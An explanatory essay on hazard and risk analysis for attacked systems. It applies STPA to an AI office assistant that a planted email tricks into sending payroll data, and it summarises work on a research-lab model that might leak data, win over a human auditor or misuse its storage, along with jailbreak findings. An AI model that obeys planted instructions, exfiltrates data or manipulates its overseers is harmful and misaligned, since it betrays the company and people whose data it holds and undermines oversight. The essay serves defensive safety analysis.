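The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no part breaks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her argument that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control, meaning who can give which commands and on the basis of what information.

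The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system won't accept. In the office assistant example, the company loses confidential information and the people described in the file lose their privacy. The hazard is that the assistant is about to send the file to an outsider. STPA defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss in the worst plausible surroundings. Those surroundings include an inbox containing a criminal's email, so the analyst needn't estimate how likely such an email is. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint, that the assistant must not send confidential files to outsiders.

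The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. The employee gives commands to the assistant, which gives commands to the file store and the mail program. An administrator decides what the assistant may open and where it may send things. File contents and incoming mail go back to the assistant as feedback, summaries go to the employee, and logs go to the administrator. In this diagram an incoming e-mail is feedback and has no authority, but the attack gets the assistant to treat it as a command, because the model can't reliably tell the two apart. An analyst who examines each arrow in turn has a good chance of spotting this.

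The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four standard questions: what if the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it going for the wrong length of time? For "send this file", the answer to the second question is the leak. The answers to the others are a contract that misses its deadline, a file that goes out before the employee has approved it, and a shared link that still works after the project has ended.

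The last step is to write a loss scenario, which explains how an unsafe command could come about. Suppose an outsider's e-mail to an employee contains a request for the payroll, and she asks an AI assistant to summarize her inbox. The assistant treats the request as hers, opens the payroll and prepares a message. The company requires her approval before the message is sent, but the approval window shows the file name without the recipient's address. She has already approved forty such windows that morning, and she approves this one too. The administrator checks the logs every Friday, but this message looks like any other that an employee approved.

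This scenario contains at least five things to fix: the model's mistake about who is asking, the missing address, the number of approvals, the weekly check, and the permission to send the payroll outside at all. Only the first is specific to an attack. The other four would also have let an accidental leak through, so the analysis doesn't need a separate branch for attackers. STPA-Sec, the security version proposed by William Young and Leveson, keeps the same steps and also looks for causes that someone could create on purpose, such as false feedback or a forged command.

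Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turn the results of such an analysis into rules that a program can enforce. In their example, which involves no attacker, a calendar assistant moves meetings and e-mails the participants. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the appointment clashes with a meeting, and the assistant tells the user's colleagues why the meeting has to move. The paper derives a requirement from the loss, which is the leak of private information, and then turns the requirement into a rule that no e-mail may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient. Software outside the model checks every action against such rules. It always blocks some actions, requires some, allows others, and asks the user about the rest.

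Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, with a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways for private data to leak. With them it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. For the office assistant, an equivalent rule would stop the payroll from being sent out, whether the cause was chance, a careless employee or a planted instruction. The result covers a model of a small system and depends on correct labels, so a confidential file marked "public" would still go out. Doshi and colleagues also accept that the assistant will be able to do less, and they recommend building assistants for narrow tasks, because precise rules are hard to write for one that does everything.

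### STPA inside an AI company

Mylius applied the method to an AI company that uses a language model to help with its own research. The model can read and write code, run experiments and use the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. One hazard, that the model "transmits sensitive data to external entities", is almost the same as the office assistant's, but here the attacker may be the model itself. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety case, which let Mylius compare the results with an existing argument.

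Mylius listed 18 hazards, followed one of them through the control structure and worked out a loss scenario for each of four unsafe commands. In one, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company is under pressure to finish a project. In another, the command that should clear the model's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody checks that it worked. He also describes a human auditor who comes to trust the model's work because the model can talk to the auditor, and a model that uses permitted storage in a way the designers hadn't foreseen. He concludes that addressing such causes would strengthen the original safety case, and that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss.

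The evidence for this is limited. The sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it isn't much of a test, and no second team analysed the same case with a different method. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things. The analysis also took its list of hazards from an assumed earlier study, left out everything that happens before the model is deployed, and did not describe a real company. On the effort required, he can point to a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial was about keeping services running and did not involve an attacker.

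Carlucci and colleagues later analysed a similar case with STPA and two related methods, again using public documents about AI companies. They found that delays can make a good safeguard useless. An alarm that takes half an hour to reach a person does little against a system that acts in seconds. In the companies' published rules, they found someone with the power to widen a model's use early, but nobody with a matching power to narrow it. The companies' unpublished rules may differ. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that another team with the same documents would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They think this is true of all such methods, and that writing the steps down helps because others can then check the judgements.

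Mylius suggests that language models could do some of the work, since the steps are well defined. This gives an attacker another way in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analyses, and it lists as one hazard a tampered system description that steers the result. For example, an attacker could plant a prompt injection in the description of the office assistant and so distort the analysis.

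### Arguing that the system is safe

The methods described so far produce lists of causes. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough despite them. Bloomfield and colleagues took an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and worked out how it would change to account for attackers. The original case argues that the device works properly now, and that it will keep doing so because it can cope with future events such as worn components. The revised case includes malicious events among these, and adds claims that the device keeps information confidential and that nobody can use it to attack itself or other systems. The description of the device's surroundings must also specify who might attack and with what resources.

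For the office assistant, the division between now and later matters a lot. Suppose the company has sent it 2,000 test e-mails with planted instructions and none has worked. That is decent evidence for the present, against attacks like the ones in the test. It supports the claim about next year only weakly, because attackers will have moved on. The later claim needs other evidence, for example that someone follows new techniques and can switch off the assistant's outgoing mail within an hour. (A case about the misuse of a chat assistant has the same structure, with harm to third parties at the top.)

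Writing out the argument also helps in assessing attackers' claims. At a security conference in 2013, Hugo Teso claimed that he could hijack an airliner with a phone, and demonstrated the attack on a flight simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a proper case would have shown how the simulator differed from the certified systems on a real aircraft. Similarly, someone who gets a payroll out of a test copy of the office assistant has shown that the model can be made to leak it, but whether the installed version would do so depends on the checks around it.

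Safety and security can also conflict. Many trains and power plants stop when something seems wrong, which is safe but makes them easy to disrupt on purpose. Similarly, if an office assistant stops at the first suspicious e-mail, an outsider could keep it stopped by sending more. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. None of the 14 methods in their survey had a specific way to represent such conflicts, so engineers still have to notice them themselves.

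Applied to the office assistant, the methods compare roughly like this:

| Method | Where the attacker enters | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined fault and attack trees | Below a basic event | A safeguard that several branches depend on | Causes nobody thought of, and rules that slowly loosen |
| Feasibility rating | As the effort each path takes | The easiest way in | Whether anyone will try |
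| HAZOP with security guide words | As a cause of a deviation | Instructions arriving inside ordinary mail | Problems that involve several parts at once |
| STPA and STPA-Sec | In the worst-case surroundings and the loss scenario | Tired approvers, late checks, confused authority | How likely or how difficult the attack is |
| Security-informed safety case | In the claims about malicious events | Missing evidence, especially about the future | Hazards that no earlier analysis supplied |

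A company could reasonably begin with STPA, because the assistant's worst leak can happen without any part failing. The company could then draw the routes it finds as a tree to see which safeguard they share.

### What the standards ask

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, is stricter than the general standard, IEC 61508. It requires engineers to carry out a security risk assessment of the safety equipment, covering the threats, their consequences, how likely they are and what the plant is doing about them. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* still finds both standards insufficient. Its main evidence is a set of weaknesses that researchers had found at nuclear plants, such as operators charging their phones from computer ports in the control room and devices that still had their factory passwords. It concludes that an engineer could satisfy either standard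 and leave all of these weaknesses in place.

Voting on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The scope of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) clarifies how the new edition applies to artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. The standard's binding requirements on malevolent action still apply only to the hazard and risk analysis. To address attacks beyond that analysis, engineers have to turn to separate security standards and to guidance on coordinating safety and security.

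ISO and IEC also have a joint programme on AI in safety equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no duties. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A committee is now writing requirements on the same three subjects, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Comments on the part with worked examples closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. An office assistant is not safety equipment, so these documents would rarely bind the company that uses it. But using a conventional function to monitor an AI system is close to what Doshi and colleagues propose for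 outgoing e-mail.

### An agreed attacker

This leaves open how strong an attacker the system must withstand, since "reasonably foreseeable" could mean an amateur or a foreign intelligence service. The nuclear industry defines that strength in advance with a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a plant's defences must defeat. Engineers had long done something similar for natural events, choosing an earthquake or flood of a certain size and building the plant to survive it.

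In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the threat that nuclear plants must defend against. Its public rule describes threats including vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and a well-armed group that may have help from an insider, but the details are secret. Plants then test their guards in mock attacks. The choice of threat also determines which defences plants pay for and which the government does. When the commission revised the rule in 2007, it left out a deliberate airliner crash on the grounds that air defence was the government's job.

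Bloomfield and colleagues use the same dividing line for computer systems. A system should withstand threats inside the design basis. For threats outside it, whether known but judged not credible or not yet thought of, the aim is to limit the damage and recover. They add that engineers must justify their choice of attacks as representative of real ones. Otherwise a company could pass any test by choosing a weak attacker.

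For the office assistant, the agreed attacker might be an outsider who can send any number of e-mails to any employee, has bought the same product to practise on, knows every published technique and has a month to work. The description might exclude a dishonest administrator or a corrupted supplier. A red team can then imitate this attacker, and if it gets the assistant to leak a single test file, the claim is false. The set of published techniques changes each month, much faster than an armed gang's strength, so the description needs a date and someone responsible for revising it.

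The state describes the attacker that a nuclear plant must defend against, whereas a company that buys an AI office assistant will usually have to write its own description. The company then needs a plan for attackers that its description leaves out, covering who can withdraw the assistant's permission to send files, how fast they can do it, and how the company would find out which files had already been sent.

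## Can an attack be given a probability?

An agreed description of the attacker specifies how strong the attacker is, but the likelihood column of a hazard analysis also requires an estimate of how often one will appear. Terrorism analysts debated in detail whether attacks could be given probabilities in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government had to divide a limited budget among a huge number of possible targets.

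They mostly worked with a formula, which appears in FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, as a widely used approach:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an outsider will try to get the payroll out of the office assistant this year, a 10% chance that the attempt will work, and a loss of $400,000 if it does. The risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × $400,000, or $20,000 a year. This is an expected loss, an average over many years, most of them without a leak. The company can compare it with the expected loss from a fire or from an employee's mistake, such as picking the wrong Anna.

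Engineers can test vulnerability and estimate consequence reasonably well. The argument was mostly about whether anyone can sensibly quantify threat, the probability of an attack.

### Terrorists in an event tree

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security finished its first assessment of the risk of bioterrorism, which ranked 28 biological agents. The department used probabilistic risk assessment, a method best known from nuclear reactor safety. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a failure such as a burst pipe and branches into everything that could happen next. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence. The department's tree had 17 stages, 12 of which were decisions by the terrorists, beginning with how often they would attack. Experts supplied probabilities for these decisions just as they would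 for a burst pipe.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the work at the department's request. In 2008 it recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. Its basic objection was that the random-event models that work well for natural disasters are poorly suited to people who pursue a goal.

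The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* considers what would happen if scientists discovered that one of the biological agents was far more dangerous than anyone had thought. In the department's model, the estimated deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists choose that agent would not change, even though terrorists would presumably learn of the discovery too. The Council's committee concluded that in a problem this complex, the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be outputs of the analysis, not inputs.

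There were also plainer mistakes in the stage of the tree that covers terrorists who strike again after a success. If, for example, each further attack has a 90% chance of getting through, they can expect ten successes, including the first, before someone stops them. The department's formula gave 1.25, and a later formula from its contractor gave 91. The committee wanted to drop this stage even with the right formula, because everybody would change their behaviour after a first attack and the old probabilities would no longer apply.

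Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that if experts had assessed the September 11 plot this way beforehand, they would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

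The analogy is weaker than it looks. In a tree with very many paths, each path has a tiny probability and the total risk is their sum, so a tiny number for one plot isn't a mistake in itself. The problem is that experts may underrate how well a planner's choices fit together. The test with the newly discovered danger is more convincing, because there the model gives the wrong answer however carefully the experts chose their numbers.

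The Department of Homeland Security said it valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but the department itself would decide which recommendations qualified. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the 2008 edition of the assessment made no changes that affected the committee's judgement.

### What the multiplication leaves out

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that the formula's terms are ambiguous, that risks calculated with it don't add up properly across targets, and that it ignores correlations among the three factors.

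Threat and vulnerability can be correlated, like the two filters that tend to miss the same requests. Suppose updates to the office assistant leave a hole open in one week out of ten, and an outsider who watches for the hole attacks only in that week. Averaged over the ten weeks, the threat and the vulnerability are both 0.1, so the formula gives a 1% chance of a leak per week. The true average is 10%, because the attempts and the holes always coincide. Engineers who assess machinery can often ignore this correlation, because no one chooses when a worn part fails.

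Vulnerability also depends on the attacker's patience, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies from day to day, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the attacker knows each day's value. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% will attack much less often but succeed 95% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so the probability that an attack succeeds has no single value unless the attacker is specified.

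### A ranking that defeats itself

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). In the passages that Brown and Cox quote, they call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They treat every probability as conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and see no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural hazards.

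Giving a deliberate attack a probability is defensible. A goalkeeper can reasonably believe there is a 60% chance that a striker will shoot to the left, even though the striker will choose deliberately. The probability describes the goalkeeper's knowledge and doesn't imply that the striker chooses at random. But if the striker learns of the estimate, they may change their choice, and the estimate may no longer hold.

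In Brown and Cox's first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. The attacks that the experts ranked as most likely now have a probability of zero, and the same would happen with any other ranking.

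The same ranking becomes self-fulfilling with an attacker who has no idea which attack will work and trusts the defender's experts. He picks whichever attack they ranked highest, so the ranking is perfectly accurate, but a random ranking would be just as accurate if he trusted it.

Both attackers follow rather artificial rules, and both need to see the defender's analysis. Companies can keep an analysis secret, but attackers can often infer much of it from the defences. If the chat assistant's developer blocks jailbreaks disguised as fiction but not those in foreign languages, anyone with an account can work out which kind the developer thought more likely.

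### Two targets

In Brown and Cox's main example, which doesn't depend on leaks, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B. Everybody agrees at the start that A has a 30% chance of working and B has a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker only wants to succeed, so he chooses whichever attack is more likely to work.

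The obvious analysis is that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should guard B heavily. Now suppose that the attacker can research B before committing and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks B. In the other 40% of cases he turns to A, which works 30% of the time.

- Guarding only B saves 900,000 lives whenever he attacks B, so the expected saving is 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
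- Guarding both lightly saves 800,000 lives whenever either attack succeeds, so the expected saving is 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the defence is better by 36,000 lives. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, and were a poor guide to the decision only because the attacker would know more by the time he acted. If the attacker's research were too weak to change his choice, guarding B would be better.

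Brown and Cox also use the example to argue that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. If the attacker can research both targets, there is a 28% chance that he finds neither would work and stays at home. They call this the lowest risk to the defender, but the chance of a successful attack is 72% whether he researches B alone or both targets, and only 60% if he can't do any research. Researching both targets only stops the attempts that would have failed, so counting attempts would wrongly suggest that his research makes the defender safer.

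Ezell's side has a fair point that the example uses probabilities throughout. The 60% chance that the research favours B is a probability of the attacker's choice, and the defender needs it to calculate the 576,000. Brown and Cox accept that a decision tree can model the attacker's future information. They object to an analysis that uses only what the defender knows today, and a careful practitioner of probabilistic risk assessment might agree with them.

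### When the records mislead

Past attacks might seem a safer guide than experts' guesses. Brown and Cox invent a set of records to show how these can mislead too:

| Attacks that succeeded | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everybody | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as easy as A for both groups. It looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is four times as dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

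The example doesn't explain why the elite attackers kept choosing the harder attack, and eleven attempts would be weak evidence in practice. Still, the chat assistant's developer could make this mistake with its own logs if experienced jailbreakers favour one technique and beginners another.

### The reply

Ezell and Collins answered in a letter to the same journal. Brown and Cox quote parts of the letter in their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell and Collins complained that the article repackaged limitations Ezell and colleagues had already acknowledged. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know, and said nobody had shown that methods from "simple toy examples" would scale to real problems.

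Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim. Such an example does disprove the claim that the formula reliably ranks risks, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the formula is a useful first approximation, since an approximation can fail in a few cases and still be useful if it does well elsewhere.

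Brown and Cox pointed out that no one had ever validated expert judgement in these assessments, and cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell and Collins objected, citing a crisis-forecasting system funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system. Simple models that relied on the recent past came close to the target, but a model that relied on nothing else would miss the start and end of every conflict. Forecasting jailbreaks from last month's success rate has the same weakness.

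Brown and Cox seem to have the stronger argument about the formula, but their claim that "better risk analysis is easy" is too strong. Their examples are invented, and they show a better analysis for a defender who already knows what research the attacker can do. Neither side documented real decisions that turned out better with its method.

### Letting the attacker respond

One replacement the critics offered is to model an attacker who sees the defence and then does the most harm he can. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and picks the defence that allows the least harm. Cox calls this two-level optimisation, and economists would recognise it as a game in which one player moves first.

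It is easy to try on the two targets. The attacker now can't do any research, but he can see the defences, and he wants to kill as many people as possible, not just to succeed. The entries are expected deaths, so the entry for an undefended B is 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000.

| Defence | He attacks A | He attacks B | What he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Guard B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
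| Guard both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

The defender should guard both A and B lightly and expect 120,000 deaths. The model gives the probability of an attack on A, so nobody had to estimate it. That probability jumps from zero to one when the defender puts all its defences into B.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* adds a third move in its chapter on alternatives, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack using resources it bought beforehand. For the office assistant, one such resource might be the ability to cut off outgoing mail. The committee recommends keeping such a capability secret only if knowing about it would change the attacker's choice.

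A model like this can also represent deterrence. In an example from *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), an attack is worth 60 units to the attacker if the defender does nothing, but his best choice is not to attack if she defends. She should therefore defend, and he probably won't attack. A manager who later saw a year without attacks might conclude that the defence was a waste of money, even though it may have deterred them.

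Models of this kind are pessimistic by design, and the committee accepts that. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts. But the model can still underestimate the damage if it is wrong about the attacker's abilities. In Brown and Cox's version, an attacker who can secretly research B causes 144,000 expected deaths when both targets are lightly defended, which is more than the model's worst case of 120,000.

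### Beliefs about the attacker

The game also assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants and what he can do. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a method that drops this assumption. David Banks, like Brown, had been on the National Research Council's committee. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain how it works. The defender takes only her own side. She puts probabilities on the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, solves his problem for him under each possibility, and so arrives at a probability for each thing he might do. Then she chooses the defence d that gives her the best average result:

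d* = the d that maximises Σ ψ(d, a) × π(a), summed over his possible attacks a

Here ψ(d, a) is how well the defender expects to do if she chooses d and the attacker chooses a, and π(a) is her probability that he chooses a. Banks and colleagues say π(a) is the hardest part to obtain. They usually estimate it by simulating many attackers who fit the defender's beliefs and counting how many choose each attack.

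Return to the attacker who only wants to succeed, and suppose the defender isn't sure whether he can research B. Let q be her probability that he can. If he can, guarding B heavily leaves 180,000 expected deaths and guarding both lightly leaves 144,000. If he can't, the figures are 60,000 and 120,000. Her expected deaths are therefore:

- guard B heavily: 180,000 × q + 60,000 × (1 − q)
- guard both lightly: 144,000 × q + 120,000 × (1 − q)

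The two are equal when q, the probability that he can do the research, is 0.625. If she thinks q is higher than that, she should split the defence. She only has to judge whether q is above or below 0.625, not estimate it precisely, and experts can usefully discuss that judgement.

The defender may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions. Banks and colleagues let her assign, for example, a one in three chance to each of three possibilities: he reasons like a game theorist, he follows no strategy, or he assumes that she follows none. If he thinks about what she is thinking, the analysis needs further layers, and Banks and colleagues warn that all of these versions take significant effort. The method can still require fewer judgements than Bayesian game theory. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a basic game with n players requires n − 1 probability distributions instead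 of n × (n − 1), which is 9 instead of 90 for ten players.

The method suits a hazard analysis that mixes accidents with attacks. One diagram in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) represents an unintentional physical threat as a chance event and the cyberattack as a decision by the attacker. In the tree for the office assistant, the wrongly attached file would keep an ordinary failure rate, and the probability of the planted instruction would come from a model of the person who might plant it.

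Brown and Cox's objection still partly applies here. A defender who has never thought of attackers doing research will in effect set q to zero, and will then put everything into B if she follows the formula.

### Choosing for the worst probability

Brown and Cox prefer a set of attack probabilities to a single one. They list the situations the attacker might be in, work out the attack probabilities for each, and call the result an uncertainty set. In their example, the chance of an attack on A is 0 if the attacker can't do any useful research, 40% if he can research B, and 30% if he can research both and prefers A when both would work. The defender then chooses the defence whose worst result across the set is least bad, which Brown and Cox call robust optimisation.

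| Expected deaths | No research | Research on B | Research on both | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Guard B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Guard both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding both lightly wins easily, without any estimate of how likely each column is. But in the first column, where the attacker can't do any research, it leads to 60,000 more deaths than guarding B. A defender who was nearly sure of that column might reasonably reject light guarding, but being nearly sure amounts to having a probability.

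The answer also depends on which columns the analyst thought to include. With the first column alone, guarding B heavily would be the robust choice. New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, so the list of columns for a language model is hard to complete, but adding a column is still easier than estimating its probability.

### Leaving the threat out

Another option is not to estimate threat at all. The National Research Council's committee advised the department to delete the stage of its tree that estimated how often terrorists would attack. It recommended comparing biological, chemical and radioactive weapons by their consequences if an attack occurred, and by the likelihood of an attack "when possible". Brown and Cox similarly wanted the department to stop guessing where risk was greatest and calculate where spending would do most to help infrastructure withstand attacks and recover.

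Conditional risk is the expected harm per attempt, or vulnerability times consequence. In the payroll example it is 0.1 × $400,000, or $40,000. Suppose that adding the recipient's address to the approval window cuts the chance of success from 10% to 4%. The conditional risk then falls to $16,000. As long as the new window doesn't attract more attempts, it is better however many there are, so the company can choose between the two windows without knowing how likely an attack is.

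The value of the better window depends on how many attacks are attempted. If the extra checking takes up $60,000 of staff time a year and saves $24,000 per attempt, it pays for itself at the third attempt each year. Somebody still has to judge whether three attempts a year is realistic, which is easier than estimating the exact number but still requires a judgement about the threat.

Conditional risk is also hard to compare with the risk of accidents. If accidents involving the wrong Anna cost the company $15,000 a year on average, and an attack costs it $40,000 per attempt, the company can't tell which matters more without knowing how often the attack is attempted. It could list the two separately or fix both, but a small firm with money to fix only one will have to guess how often it gets attacked.

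The word "attempt" also needs a definition. One e-mail from an amateur and a month of work by a skilled team are both attempts, but the e-mail may have almost no chance of success while the team is almost certain to succeed. The nuclear industry handles this by describing the attacker in advance, in a design basis threat. Some designers of AI agents go further and assume that a prompt injection has already succeeded, which also removes vulnerability from the calculation and leaves only the consequences.

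## How is likelihood modelled when attackers learn and defences change?

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring attacks by effort instead of time. An engineer can then ask how much effort a system can withstand before it is breached. Counting attempts would not show this, because a careless e-mail and a month of skilled work each count as one. Drivers similarly judge a tyre by miles driven instead of age, since a tyre hardly wears while the car is parked.

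### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers choose a unit that matches the strain on the equipment. For the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, they may count failures per demand instead of per year, because the system doesn't determine how many emergencies occur. For ordinary software, they count the hours it spends running. Under deliberate attack, Littlewood and colleagues argue, the strain comes from the attacker's effort, such as money, elapsed time, experience and ability. Effort includes work the victim can't see. If an outsider buys the office assistant a company uses and practises on it for a fortnight before sending one e-mail, the attack has taken a fortnight's effort, although the company's logs record only the e-mail. Effort also covers attacks where time doesn't matter, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

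*A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University in Sweden, adds education, computer time and time online to the components of attacker effort. Combining them requires weights that are hard to justify. LAAS, a French laboratory that worked on a later measure called mean effort to failure, lists arbitrary weights among the measure's problems and concludes that the field needs real attack data. People who test AI models mostly avoid weighting by counting one thing, usually an expert's working hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead counts dollars, and reports a more than hundredfold spread between four leading models.

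Let E be the effort that attackers will have spent when the next breach happens. Nobody knows E in advance, so it has a probability distribution, which Littlewood and colleagues describe with a "security function":

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent an amount of effort e. It starts at 1 and can only fall. How steeply it falls at a given point is f(e), the probability density of E. Dividing that by R(e) gives the rate at which a system that has held so far gives way:

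h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack and an 81% chance of surviving 110. If it survives the first 100 hours, the chance of a breach in the next ten is 9 in 90, or 10%, so h is about 1% per hour. Statisticians call h the hazard rate, but it is unrelated to the hazards in a hazard analysis, so "breach rate" is a clearer name.

In the simplest case the breach rate is a constant, λ, and R(e) = exp(−λe). At one breach per 1,000 hours, the system has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours and a 50% chance of surviving 693 hours. A constant rate also means that a system that has held for 5,000 hours is as likely to be breached in the next hour as one that attackers have just found.

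### Best ideas first

A constant failure rate is a reasonable model for accidental failures. A program receives a long stream of inputs, each with a small chance of triggering a bug, so the time until the first failure is roughly exponential, even if some inputs are riskier than others. This holds if those chances don't change over time and the inputs depend little on one another.

Attackers probably violate both conditions. An attacker who wants to save effort tries her best ideas first. Suppose she has three, each taking ten hours, with a 30%, a 10% and a 2% chance of working. The breach rate falls as she goes down the list. But she also learns from failure, for example by noticing which wording a filter reacts to, which raises the rate. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel, so that a constant rate would happen to be a fair approximation. They treated this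 as an open question for experiments.

Unlike any one attacker, the owner of a public chat assistant sees all the attackers. They rank their ideas differently, and most give up quickly. If they come one after another and each puts in a little effort, the whole stream looks like a series of fresh starts, and Littlewood and colleagues think the owner might then be justified in assuming a constant rate. That seems reasonable for a chat assistant on an ordinary day, but not when attackers share what they have learned on a forum.

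R(e) might also level off above zero, meaning that some systems would survive unlimited effort. If the office assistant has no access to the payroll, for example, an attacker can't get the payroll from it, however many e-mails they send. That assumption is harder to justify for chat assistants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that every system it had tested had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across a range of harmful requests.

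Likelihood is also hard to model because attacks have no fixed operational profile, or usual mix of inputs. Reliability engineers can in principle list every possible input, even if the list is too long to be practical. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for attacks, and an attack that was unimaginable at the start can become steadily more probable as people spend more effort on the system. Even a complete record of what users typed into the chat assistant in March would not include a technique invented in April.

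Once somebody has found a weakness, breaches come in clusters. An unrepaired bug in ordinary software keeps causing failures at a steady rate, which is the easiest case to model, but an unrepaired security hole lets the finder back in with little further effort. If someone spends 900 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it to ask 900 forbidden questions over the following week, dividing breaches by hours worked gives a rate of about one an hour, which is too high for the search and too low for the week after it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore define E as the effort up to the first breach through a particular weakness. The harm that follows from that breach is calculated separately.

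### Students with permission to break in

Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues (1994), in *On measurement of operational security*, reported a pilot experiment to find out whether anyone could collect such data. The Chalmers thesis describes two experiments, the first of their kind as far as its author knew, in which researchers monitored a group of people who had permission to attack a given computer system. According to a 1995 chapter by Littlewood and colleagues, the aim was to measure both the effort put into the attacks and the reward from them.

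The most useful results come from two 1997 papers by Jonsson and Olovsson, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* and its companion, *Security intrusion process*, in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that an attack goes through three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker is finding her way around, and any breach is mostly luck. In the standard phase, she works through established methods and succeeds far more often. When those run out, she enters the innovative phase, where she has to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again.

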